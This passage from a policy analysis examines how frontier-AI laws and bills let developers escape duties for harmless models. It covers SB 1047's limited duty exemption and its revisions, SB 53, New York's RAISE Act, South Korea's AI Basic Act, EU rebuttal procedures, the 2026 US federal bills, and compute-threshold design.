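Unlike the EU's capability argument, California's exemption depended on whether a model could enable any of the listed harms. Even the best model in the world could have qualified if it could not, while a model two years behind the leaders would have failed if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

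The developer also had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, after allowing for a reasonable safety margin and for "posttraining modifications". These included further training, new tools or data, the removal of safeguards and combination with other software. A developer could not rely on refusal training, because a capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

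Suppose a developer tests its model on 100 tasks involved in attacking a power grid, and experts think a model that completes 60 of them would seriously help an attacker. The version planned for release completes 35, and it completes 48 after experts fine-tune it and give it tools. That is still below 60, but the developer must also consider what people might achieve with untried methods. The bill did not specify how large the margin should be, so the developer would have to decide whether 12 tasks was enough and defend that choice later if the state challenged it.

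The April draft also put no limit on how much further training a developer had to consider, even though almost any model could become dangerous with enough of it. The California Legislature's draft of 5 June partly addressed this by no longer counting a model as a "derivative" of the original if it was fine-tuned with more than 25% of the original compute. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit would be 5 × 10^25. The June draft did not explicitly apply this limit to posttraining modifications, but a developer could have argued that a model modified beyond it was somebody else's new model.

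### Claiming the exemption

A developer could claim the exemption before or after training. A developer that could not claim it before training could still train the model, but first had to take on the full set of duties, including a safety and security protocol. It also had to follow government guidance and industry best practice, and hold off training if there was still an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, would use a hazardous capability to cause one of the listed harms.

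The protocol had to identify the tests and results that would justify an exemption, so the developer had to set a pass mark before it saw the finished model's scores. The protocol also had to explain how the testing accounted for fine-tuning by experts and for the safety margin, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer could revise the protocol later but had to send the new version within 10 business days to the Frontier Model Division, an office the bill would have created in California's Department of Technology.

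If a model passed the tests after training, the developer had to certify this to the Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury, giving its reasons, testing methods and results. It had to do so within 90 days, and no later than 30 days after it began offering the model commercially or to the public. A developer that claimed the exemption before training also had to certify under penalty of perjury, but it only had to give the basis for its decision, since there were no test results.

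A developer with an exemption for a model did not need a protocol, the required security measures, a shutdown capability or an annual certificate of compliance, and it could release the model without the safeguards that the bill otherwise required. It still had to publish its prices if it sold access to the model, respect the bill's whistleblower protections and report some safety incidents within 72 hours. For example, it had to report if the model acted on its own in a way that materially increased the risk of someone using a hazardous capability, but not if the model was stolen.

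The April draft required capability tests only for covered models without an exemption. A developer that claimed the exemption before training never had to test the finished model, so its forecast of the model's capabilities could go unchecked.

### The comparison route

A developer that claimed the exemption before training had no model to test, so the April draft let it compare the planned model with another one. The planned model qualified if it would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks, and have no greater general capability, than either a model that already had an exemption or a non-covered model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". The draft did not state that comparison was the only way to qualify before training, but without one, a developer would have had to vouch for a model stronger than any known to be harmless.

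Three hypothetical companies show how this would have worked. A search company plans to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. No covered model has an exemption yet, and the company expects its model to outperform every non-covered model, so it has nothing to compare its model with. It writes a protocol, secures its computers and trains the model under the full set of duties. It then tests the model for several months, and even after outside experts fine-tune it, the model doesn't come close to having a hazardous capability. The company certifies the results, and the model becomes exempt.

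A carmaker then plans to train a model for an in-car assistant, using 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and an older design. It expects the model to be weaker than the search company's, both on every relevant benchmark and in general capability. It certifies this forecast under penalty of perjury and starts training without writing a protocol or running any tests of its own.

A start-up plans to train a model with 10^27 FLOP, which should be stronger than both the search company's model and every non-covered model. It cannot claim the exemption by comparison, so it trains under the full set of duties. The start-up then finds in testing that the model, with suitable tools, can plan and carry out attacks on power grids that would be much harder without it, so it cannot claim the exemption after training either. It may still release the model if its safeguards reduce the risk enough, but it must certify its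 compliance every year. If it had found nothing close to a hazardous capability, the model would have become exempt, and weaker models could then have qualified by comparison with it.

The benchmark condition was stricter than it looks because benchmark scores vary somewhat by chance and the new model had to score lower on all the relevant tests. Suppose there are 20 tests and the carmaker's model, though weaker overall, has a 5% chance of scoring higher on each. If the results are independent, the chance that it scores lower on all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The carmaker would also have to forecast these scores before training, and the bill did not list the benchmarks.

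But the comparison could also be too lenient, because it measured general ability and the danger might come from a special skill. A model trained mainly on virology papers might do worse than the search company's model on every common benchmark but be much better at designing viruses. Read literally, the comparison route would have let this model qualify for the exemption. The state could have argued that its developer ignored a foreseeable risk, but only after the developer had trained the model without the bill's security measures.

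At first, developers would probably have seldom claimed the exemption by comparing their model with a non-covered one. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations should normally be more capable than models trained with less, unless its developer used poor data or an inefficient method. The telecoms company could have made good use of this comparison if it had repeated its mistake with ten times the compute.

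### Mistakes and penalties

A developer that made a good-faith error in claiming the exemption before training still counted as compliant as long as it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the ordinary duties. Suppose the carmaker finishes training on 1 May and discovers on 12 May that its model is better at programming than the search company's. It has until 31 May to report this. If it discovers the same thing in September, after the model is in thousands of cars, the clause no longer protects it.

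The good-faith clause covered only claims made before training. If the search company had tested its finished model and overlooked a hazardous capability, a separate rule would have applied, under which an "unreasonable" exemption did not release a developer from its duties. An exemption was unreasonable if the developer reached the wrong conclusion because it had ignored foreseeable risks or foreseeable weaknesses in its testing. A developer that tested carelessly but reached the right conclusion did not break this rule.

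A risk or weakness was foreseeable if a developer of a comparable model, a government standards body, or a testing organisation cited by such a body had identified it by the time of release. The draft did not require the other developer to have published its finding. Read literally, this meant the search company could have been at fault for missing a weakness that only a competitor knew about. The carmaker, which made its decision before training, would have had to answer for everything those groups discovered up to the day it released the model.

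California's attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules. The court could impose a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. If the carmaker had spent $120 million excluding labour, the limits would have been $12 million and $36 million. The court could also order the developer to delete the model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Developers risked prosecution for perjury if they made a statement in a certificate that they knew to be false, but not if they made an honest mistake.

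### How the wording changed

The legislature printed twelve versions of SB 1047 between February and September 2024, according to *Bill Texts* (2024) on the legislation-tracking site LegiScan. The exemption changed in several of them.

| Version | Change to the exemption |
|---|---|
| 7 February | The bill as introduced contains a "positive safety determination" |
| 20 March | A clause protects developers who report good-faith errors |
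| 8 April | The comparison route also requires no greater general capability |
| 16 April | The new name is "limited duty exemption", and considering it becomes optional |
| 5 June | "Provide reasonable assurance" replaces "reasonably exclude the possibility" |
| 20 June | First version after the committee hearing that abolished the exemption |

Under the original version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), every developer of a new covered model "shall determine" before training whether it could make a positive safety determination, but was free to conclude that it could not. At this stage a comparison required only lower benchmark scores, so a developer could have qualified with a model that was more capable in ways the benchmarks did not measure. The draft of 8 April closed this gap by adding the condition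 on general capability.

The good-faith clause appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill's 20 March version. The original provisions on claims made before training lacked it, so the carmaker could have broken the law just by training a model that turned out better than it had forecast.

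The changes of 16 April affected how the exemption was presented more than the test for it. The old name, "positive safety determination", suggested that the developer was vouching for the model's safety in general, when it only had to rule out a short list of extreme harms. The new name, "limited duty exemption", described what the developer gained. The April draft also replaced "shall determine" with "may determine", which made clear that a developer could skip the determination and comply with the full set of duties.

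The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on 21 May with the test's original wording unchanged. The 5 June draft changed the test to require the developer to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. It added that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Auditors also use the term "reasonable assurance" for a high but not absolute level of confidence.

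The June wording made an honest claim easier to defend. Suppose the search company's tests leave it 97% confident that its model is harmless. Under the earlier wording, an opponent could argue that the company had not excluded the remaining 3% possibility of harm. Under the June wording, the company could reply that the bill did not require certainty. Neither version gave a percentage, and a court might have treated the two phrases alike because both involved reasonableness.

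The June draft also simplified the comparison. It dropped the performance test for covered models, along with the benchmarks used in the comparison. A new model now needed "equal or lesser general capability", so the carmaker would no longer have had to predict a lower score on every benchmark. But the draft did not define general capability, and experts could easily disagree about which of two models had more of it.

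The June draft also changed the baseline for judging whether a capability was hazardous. A capability now counted as hazardous only if it made a harm significantly easier to cause than it would be with non-covered and exempt models alone. If an exempt model already gave an attacker some help, a new model that gave the same help would not count as hazardous. This was fairer to the new model's developer, but each exemption could slightly raise the level of help the bill allowed.

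After the Senate vote, MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported that Wiener was trying to answer criticism from industry. Criticism of the exemption continued.

### The argument over certifying a negative

The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, argued that no developer could honestly claim the exemption. The chamber wrote that a developer had to train and test a model to find out whether it qualified, but had to decide whether it qualified before training it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the chamber as calling this a "perpetual catch-22" that would stop companies from training frontier models altogether.

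The bill's text does not support that description. A developer that could not decide before training could train under the ordinary duties and claim the exemption afterwards, as the search company does in the example. Even the February version, which required every developer to consider the question, let them answer no. Only an unreasonable risk of severe harm would have prevented training, under a rule separate from the exemption.

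The chamber was right, more narrowly, that a company at the frontier could not get an exemption when it would have helped most, before paying for extra security, a shutdown capability and a protocol. The search company had to pay for all three even though its model turned out to be harmless. An exemption after training spared it only the continuing duties.

Testing a model after training would not remove another difficulty, because a poor score may only mean that the testers did too little. The developer also had to account for modifications by other people, including ones using techniques that did not exist yet. A cautious lawyer might have advised against certifying this, especially under penalty of perjury. The June wording reduced the problem by stating that certainty was not required, but the developer still had to guess how much testing a court would consider enough.

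Defenders replied that most developers would never face the problem. They expected perhaps three companies to be working at the highest capability level not yet known to be hazardous. Those companies would do the expensive testing, and developers with less capable models could then qualify at little cost by comparing their models with the tested ones. Defenders also expected exemptions to be common, because the first models above 10^26 FLOP probably could not cause the listed harms.

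This would have helped a company like the carmaker, as long as another company had already tested its own model and claimed the exemption. The search company would have gained relief by testing its model, but it had no reason to help competitors avoid the expense of testing. The Frontier Model Division would have published summaries of annual certificates, but exempt developers did not have to file them, so the carmaker might have had to learn of the exemption from the search company itself.

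The exemption's benefits would also have shrunk once the best models became dangerous. The strongest exempt model would then be just below the hazardous level, and comparison with it would help only developers of weaker models. As computing became cheaper and methods improved, more companies would train models stronger than that and have to comply in full. Supporters' prediction that most developers could qualify easily would therefore have held only for an early period of unknown length, though they could fairly reply that the exemption was meant to exclude models that might be dangerous.

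### Why the committee removed it

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill on 18 June 2024. In its analysis, the committee gave two reasons for abolishing the exemption. First, it considered the requirement that developers assess a model "before it exists" confusing, and quoted the chamber's objection in support. Second, it reasoned that the bill was based on the idea that advanced models above a certain amount of compute are inherently risky, so it made "little sense to fully exempt a subset" of them.

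The first reason supports removing only the exemption claims made before training, but the committee also removed claims based on tests of a finished model. The committee could have kept those and required the search company to support its claim with test results. Lawmakers could also have kept the comparison route and required a quick test after training to check that the model was as weak as its developer had predicted.

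The second reason is hard to reconcile with the rest of the committee's analysis. A few paragraphs earlier, the committee wrote that models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be "completely harmless", and that testing them rigorously might make no sense five years later. It preferred instead to let the Frontier Model Division change the compute threshold by regulation, starting in 2027. Harmless models would then leave the bill's scope as a group, once a public body had studied the evidence.

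Under that approach an official decides, which avoids the exemption's most serious weakness. The exemption let a company judge its own model despite having a financial interest in the answer, and a company that used the comparison route did not have to test the result. The committee's analysis began with an open letter from current and former AI company employees, who warned of "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The committee did not cite these incentives as a reason for abolishing the exemption, although they would have been a better reason than either of the two it gave.

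The committee also closed a loophole for derivative models. Earlier drafts exempted these models from most duties and counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a developer could have trained a model, copied it to other machines and argued that the copy was exempt. The committee's amendments made developers responsible for derivatives under their control as well as for the original model.

Some supporters of the bill objected that removing the exemption made compliance more expensive without improving safety, since writing a protocol for a model that cannot cause severe harm does not make it safer. Companies behind the frontier would lose the most, because they could no longer claim an exemption from the bill's duties before training. A developer could still argue in its safety protocol that its model was too weak to be dangerous, but it had to write the protocol, carry out the assessment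 and submit to audits.

The objection is right about cost, although the cost was probably modest compared with that of training. The committee considered the duties "not onerous" and wrote that the risk assessments resembled procedures that leading developers already claimed to follow. That would not have helped the carmaker much, since it had no safety team. But by then the bill applied only to models whose computing cost exceeded $100 million, so even spending $2 million on compliance would have added less than 2% to that cost.

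The safety objection depends on exempt models actually being harmless. Some developers would have misjudged their models, and a dangerous model that was wrongly exempted could have reached the public with no required tests or protection against theft. The benefit of removing the exemption depends on how often that would have happened, and there is no evidence on this because no developer ever claimed an exemption. The case for removal was stronger for exemptions based on comparison with another model than for those based on thorough tests that outsiders could repeat.

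### What replaced the exemption

After the June amendments, the bill required every developer of a covered model to prepare a protocol before training and assess the model before using or releasing it. According to a July summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), the protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Reasonable assurance" had defined the exemption in early June, and it now also described a duty that applied to every covered-model developer.

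Lawmakers softened this duty before the final vote. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required "reasonable care" instead of reasonable assurance. To give reasonable assurance, a developer must be able to say with confidence that the model will not be too dangerous, whereas reasonable care is a standard for the developer's conduct, which a developer can meet and still turn out to be wrong about the model.

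The final text also gave weaker models some relief without exempting them. It required developers to adopt security measures "appropriate in light of the risks" and appropriate safeguards against critical harm, so the search company could have used its test results to justify lighter precautions. It would still have had to be able to shut the model down, publish a redacted protocol, keep detailed test records, hire an independent auditor each year from 2026 and send the attorney general an annual statement of compliance.

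After lawmakers removed the exemption, the cost test was the main way a model above the compute threshold could still fall outside the bill. They had added the test two weeks earlier, on 5 June, and it stayed in the final text. A newly trained model was covered only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average market prices. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, the carmaker's run would cost $84 million and would not be covered. The search company's run, at $140 million, and the start-up's, at $700 million, would be.

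The cost test was much easier to apply than the exemption because the carmaker needed only a price and a compute estimate, not a prediction of what its model could do. But the test would have excluded more powerful models every year as computing became cheaper. If performance per dollar doubled every two years, $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024, 2.9 × 10^26 in 2026 and 5.7 × 10^26 in 2028. A model as large as the search company's would have fallen outside the bill by 2026, whether or not it was dangerous. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recognised this problem and noted that only the legislature could change the $100 million figure, which would also rise with inflation.

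The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024 and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a log of the bill's progress. Newsom then convened a group of experts to propose a new framework for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). That document analyses SB 53, Wiener's 2025 bill on large AI developers.

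## What other ways out have laws and bills offered?

SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, gives a developer no way to argue that its particular model is harmless. The law counts any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations as a "frontier model", however badly it performs. Some other laws and bills exempt harmless models without judging them individually, either by excluding whole kinds of model or developer or by tying the rules to what other models can already do.

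### State laws with no exit for a single model

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier-AI laws that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same 10^26 compute threshold as California's SB 53. Both laws also have a revenue test, but it applies only to "large" frontier developers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. Neither law has a procedure for contesting the status of a single model.

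SB 53 also gives California's regulators no power to cover a capable model below its compute threshold, whereas the European Commission can designate such a model. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) listed the changes that lawmakers had made to answer the bill's opponents. One excluded models below the threshold, and another removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

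Most of SB 53's duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, a figure that lawmakers raised from $100 million. Suppose the telecoms company repeats its mistake with ten times the compute, using 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model that still performs worse than free models a fraction of its size. The company has revenue of $3 billion a year, so it must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, publish a report on the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A start-up with revenue of $20 million that trained the same harmless model would not need the framework and could publish a shorter report.

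The telecoms company can still use its poor test results under SB 53, which lets a large developer set the capability levels at which its safeguards apply. The company can write that its model is far below all of them and needs few precautions. No official has to agree first, but the company must publish its reasoning, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's lawmakers similarly called for due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks" in the findings of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

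An exemption matters less to a developer when the duties are light. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that OpenAI once advocated licences for powerful models, and finds an emerging consensus on the milder approach of requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Writing a framework for a weak model wastes some staff time but doesn't delay the model's release.

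South Korea avoids the problem by setting conditions besides compute. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of very large systems to assess and reduce risks and to monitor safety incidents. The government's decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, but the duties apply only if the system also uses the most advanced technology of the day and threatens serious and widespread effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. The telecoms company's new model would meet only the compute condition, so the duties wouldn't apply and the company wouldn't have to rebut anything.

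The Korean approach still requires someone to judge whether a system is advanced and dangerous. The Act lets a company ask the science ministry to confirm whether its product is "high-impact AI", a separate category for sensitive uses such as health care and hiring. The Act offers no such confirmation for the category based on compute. A company must therefore assess the extra conditions itself, much as it would under a self-declared exemption but without having to declare anything, and risk the ministry disagreeing later.

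### Leaving out whole categories

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024), a draft bill from a Washington advocacy group, would have gone much further than the state laws by creating a federal agency with the power to license advanced AI. According to *RTFB*, a section-by-section review by the newsletter writer thezvi, a system that used less than 10^24 FLOP in its final training run would initially have counted as low-concern and faced no restrictions. At or above that level, the developer would have had to register its training plan, test the system every month, and stop training if the system scored 80% on any of certain benchmarks.

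High-concern systems, those with dangerous capabilities or close to the frontier, needed separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and release. A substantial change to any of these required a new application. Without an easy way out, these rules could have heavily burdened companies whose models had nothing to do with the dangers the bill addressed.

The bill offered a "fast-track" exemption form of less than two pages. It gave examples of systems that should qualify, including self-driving cars, navigation, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. When a critic in *Reason* magazine complained that the bill would regulate harmless systems such as weather models, the Center for AI Policy's director replied that it explicitly exempted them (Green-Lowe, in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*). According to thezvi, the exemption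 would not have been automatic, because the developer would still have had to file the form.

The list leaves out some systems because they lack dangerous capabilities and others because their intended use is harmless. A weather model, for example, works on temperatures and pressures and can't write malware. A search engine may be harmless as a product but run on a general-purpose language model that can write malware. thezvi objected that eligibility should depend mainly on a system's underlying capabilities, and asked how the agency would know that a developer used the system only as claimed. He accepted that the form might make sense for small jobs, such as adapting an existing model to recommend products.

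Suppose a company trains a large language model from scratch and describes it on the form as a search engine. If the agency checks only the intended use, the company gets the fast track for a model it could later turn into a programming agent. If the agency tests the model's capabilities, it needs more than a two-page form. A category exclusion is therefore most reliable when the model's design or training data rules out dangerous abilities, as with a model trained on weather data. The EU's exclusion for models that can perform only a narrow range of tasks comes closer to this than an exclusion for search engines would.

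A 2025 version of the bill from the Center for AI Policy used broader categories. It exempted developers of narrow AI and developers that spent less than $1 billion on training. The spending limit is simple to apply but, like the cost test in SB 1047, it would exempt increasingly powerful models as computing became cheaper.

Lawmakers can also exclude particular kinds of developer. The first version of RAISE, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025 and later replaced, did not count accredited colleges and universities as large developers to the extent that they were doing academic research. The argument for such an exclusion is that it protects research, since a university's model can be as dangerous as a company's. The exclusion would make little difference at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because few universities could afford such a training run. It would matter more if computing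 became much cheaper, but then more universities could also train models worth worrying about.

### Relief that follows other models

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a US export rule of January 2025, exempted some models without requiring an application. It required licences to export the weights of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with at least 10^26 operations. The rule left out open-weight models, which anyone can download, and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, just before companies had to comply.

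Suppose the search company has a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and no open-weight model is as good. The company needs a licence to send the weights to many countries. If another company then publishes the weights of a more powerful model, the search company no longer needs a licence, even though its own model hasn't changed and it has proved nothing about the model's safety. The telecoms company's weak model would never have needed a licence, because better open-weight models were available before it was finished.

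This makes sense for an export rule, because stopping a foreign military from buying a model achieves very little if it can download a better one for free. The reasoning is less persuasive in a law about accidents and misuse. A closed model that can help someone attack a power grid is still dangerous if an open model can do so too, especially if the closed model is easier to use or has more users. Under such an exemption, publishing one dangerous model would also free the developers of many others from their duties. SB 1047's June 2024 draft had a mild form of this risk because it judged each new model against the help that exempt models already gave.

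A rule of this kind also needs a measure of model power that everyone accepts, or the relief will not be automatic. Anyone can compare training compute, but one huge, badly trained open-weight model could then exempt many better closed ones. Comparing capabilities requires tests, and developers and officials will argue over the results.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Its third draft proposed relief based on a model's origin, according to *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register. A provider that had completed the safety process for one model would not have to repeat it for a "safely derived" version, such as a smaller copy or one with further training. The original had to be on the market with no unresolved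 safety or security flaws.

The new version could not score higher than the original on any leading benchmark of general capability, beyond a negligible margin of error. The provider could not make changes intended to increase the model's capabilities or weaken its safeguards, and the new version did not qualify if the provider foresaw new ways for it to cause systemic risk. This resembles SB 1047's comparison route, but it is safer because the two models are closely related and the original has been through a full assessment. A company that compares its planned model with another company's unrelated model has much less evidence to rely on.

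The industry paper proposed a looser test, which a new version would meet if it scored no higher than the original in a majority of the relevant benchmark categories. It suggested six categories, including general reasoning, software engineering, and "autonomy, planning and tool use". A new version could be far better at software engineering and autonomous work, the two categories that matter most for hacking, and still pass if it had not improved in the other four. The remaining conditions might catch such a model, but they depend more on the provider's own judgement. The paper's objection to the stricter rule is still reasonable, because a harmless model can beat its predecessor on one of many tests by chance. A wider margin of error would solve that problem while still counting every category.

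### The federal bills of 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter *Transformer*, compares three major proposals to regulate frontier AI that were before the US Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The comparison mentions no waiver or exemption for individual models in any of the three.

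The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of them. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and four other members, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since put forward a revised version without him. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and then sorts developers by size.

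| Category of developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| "Large" under SB 53 | More than $500 million in a year | No test |
| "Large" under the July FRONTIER Act | More than $50 million over three years | At least $1 billion over three years |
| "Very large" under the July FRONTIER Act | More than $5 billion over three years | At least $10 billion over three years |

Only large developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year. Very large ones would also need continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Under the July text, the telecoms company would have none of these duties. It earns $9 billion in three years, but its training run cost about $84 million, and it would have to spend more than ten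 times that on AI to count as large.

The spending test would help companies that train one big model as a sideline, and these are probably the companies most likely to train a bad one. It would not help a leading laboratory, whose framework has to cover all its frontier models, including weak ones. A company that spent $3 billion on a dangerous model but had little revenue would also escape the duties of a large developer, because the July text requires both high spending and revenue above $50 million. An earlier federal draft went further and, as FPF notes, made revenue above $50 million a condition of being a frontier developer at all.

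Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. Approval can work as a way out if officials quickly clear models that are obviously weak, but under a licensing law even a harmless model can't go on sale until they do. A short form for obvious cases, like the Center for AI Policy's, would be more useful under such a law than under one that only requires developers to publish documents.

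The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, who first released an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them, and would require models to meet government safety standards. Most of its measures would start after 18 months.

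Under this arrangement the telecoms company would not need to convince anyone with its own test results, because the government would have tested the model too. That removes much of the worry about developers judging their own models. But government testing would be an expensive way to identify weak models, and the evaluators' time would be better spent elsewhere. To save that time, the sponsors could let evaluators stop early when a model failed basic tests, which would be an off-ramp run by the government.

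### Raising the threshold

All these arrangements leave the threshold in place. Changing it is the simplest way to free many models from the rules at once, and the case for doing so in the EU rests largely on how many models exceed it. Epoch AI had counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. The Centre for the Governance of AI expects more than 100 by the end of 2028, and forecasts with 90% confidence that 45 to 148 models will be above 10^26 FLOP by then. That range counts every model ever trained above 10^26 FLOP, including those that newer models have replaced.

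Erben and colleagues recommended using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They argued that a compute threshold can't track a fixed level of capability for long, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach that level, but that it can still identify the most advanced models. The EU threshold was already too low for that purpose in mid-2025. On the lowest forecast, even a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover at least twice as many models as they wanted by 2028.

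The industry paper in the lobby register asked the European Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before the duties began in August 2025. It argued that 10^25 was "too blunt" and covered less capable models than lawmakers had intended. It also objected to draft rules that added the compute used to modify a model to the compute used to train it. Under those rules, a small company that made a minor change to a model just under the threshold could have become responsible for a systemic-risk model. The paper warned that developers might skip small safety improvements to avoid this.

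Raising the threshold would have helped only the companies between the old threshold and the new one. A developer just below 10^26 would then have faced the same problem. If the goal was to cover only the leaders, the higher threshold also would not have worked for long. At the pace at which training compute grew between GPT-4 and Grok-3, a tenfold increase in the threshold offsets only about a year and a half of growth, and Grok-3 had already passed the higher threshold that the industry paper proposed.

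One alternative is a threshold that adjusts automatically. The Centre for the Governance of AI also considered a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. With Grok-3 as the largest, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-4 would no longer be covered. The median forecast was that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which fits well with Erben and colleagues' target. The rule would not require officials to decide when to update the threshold or developers to file anything.

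But a moving threshold would make each company's duties depend on its competitors' training runs, which are often secret. A single wasteful run could also raise the threshold for everyone. If somebody trained a poor model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, every model below 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be exempt from the duties, including some of the best in the world. A regulator could prevent this by ignoring runs that produced weak models, but it would then have to judge capabilities again.

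Raising the threshold has a more basic drawback if the concern is how dangerous a model is, not how it ranks against others. It exempts even the strongest models below the new threshold, and those keep improving. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 2028 could match one trained with 8 × 10^26 in 2026. Under a threshold of 10^26, the 2028 model would have no automatic duties, and if it was well behind the leading models, the European Commission might be unable to designate it individually.

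Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the regulator could raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. It would have to review them at least every two years and publish its conclusions. Any increase would take at least 180 days to take effect and would apply only to later obligations. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill leaned toward tightening instead. It required yearly reviews of whether the thresholds for high-concern systems were adequate, and thezvi objected that the agency should also have to consider whether they were still necessary.

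The FRONTIER Act's regulator would have to choose the levels that best include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. No single compute figure can do both. If the regulator could only raise the figure, it could exempt harmless large models but not cover dangerous small ones. The EU combines an adjustable threshold with individual rebuttals and individual designation, which is more complicated but can correct both kinds of error.

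### Single models, an optional test or a fixed line

Rebuttals work best for unusual cases. If the Commission wrongly accepts one, it exempts a single model, whereas mistakenly raising the threshold exempts every model between the old threshold and the new one. But rebuttals take staff time that a higher threshold does not. If the providers of half the models forecast to be above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 filed arguments, the AI Office's small safety unit would have at least 50 cases to decide. A regulator could reduce that number by raising the threshold to exclude plainly outdated models and keeping rebuttals for models that are large and new but weak, such as the telecoms company's.

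The industry paper also proposed an optional capability test, which would let a provider rely on test results instead of its compute figure. The paper calls capability evaluations "the best metric" but accepts that benchmarks don't yet give enough legal certainty to replace compute, because models soon reach the top scores and new tests keep replacing old ones. Because the test would be optional, providers who wanted the certainty of a compute figure could still rely on one.

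Only providers who expected to pass would choose the test, so it would exempt weak large models but would not find capable small ones. Any exemption procedure has this limit, so it is no reason to reject this one. The main advantage over the existing EU procedure would be a published pass mark. A provider with a mid-ranking model could check where it stood before filing, and the Commission would not have to decide in each case how close to the frontier is too close. Choosing the mark and keeping it current would be difficult. The paper makes the test optional because benchmarks go out of date, but an out-of-date benchmark also can't reliably show that a model is weak.

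There is also a reasonable case for a fixed threshold with no exit, as in SB 53. Developers know their duties before they start training, officials don't spend time on exemptions, and nobody gains by making a model look weak. Developers can still apply lighter precautions to a harmless model within their frameworks. Because the frameworks are public, outsiders can challenge a claim that a model is weak, which they can't easily do when a company argues its case privately to a regulator. More models will cross a fixed threshold over time, but a company that already has a framework can cover another weak model with little extra work.

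That case depends on the duties being light. Much of the work the EU requires for a systemic-risk model is hard to justify for a model that is worse than free alternatives. Under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, the telecoms company would also lose sales while it waited for approval. A legislature that starts with a transparency law and no exit would therefore need to reconsider whether to offer one if it later added licences or mandatory security measures.

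## Who has to prove what, and how strongly?

The EU's rebuttal procedure and SB 1047's limited duty exemption both require the company to show why the extra duties should not apply to its model, but they differ on almost everything else. This table compares the EU rules with the exemption as the California Legislature had drafted it in spring 2024.

| | EU AI Act | SB 1047, spring 2024 drafts |
|---|---|---|
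| Who decides | The European Commission | The developer, which certifies its decision under penalty of perjury |
| When | After the provider notifies the Commission, often before training | Before training, or after testing the finished model |
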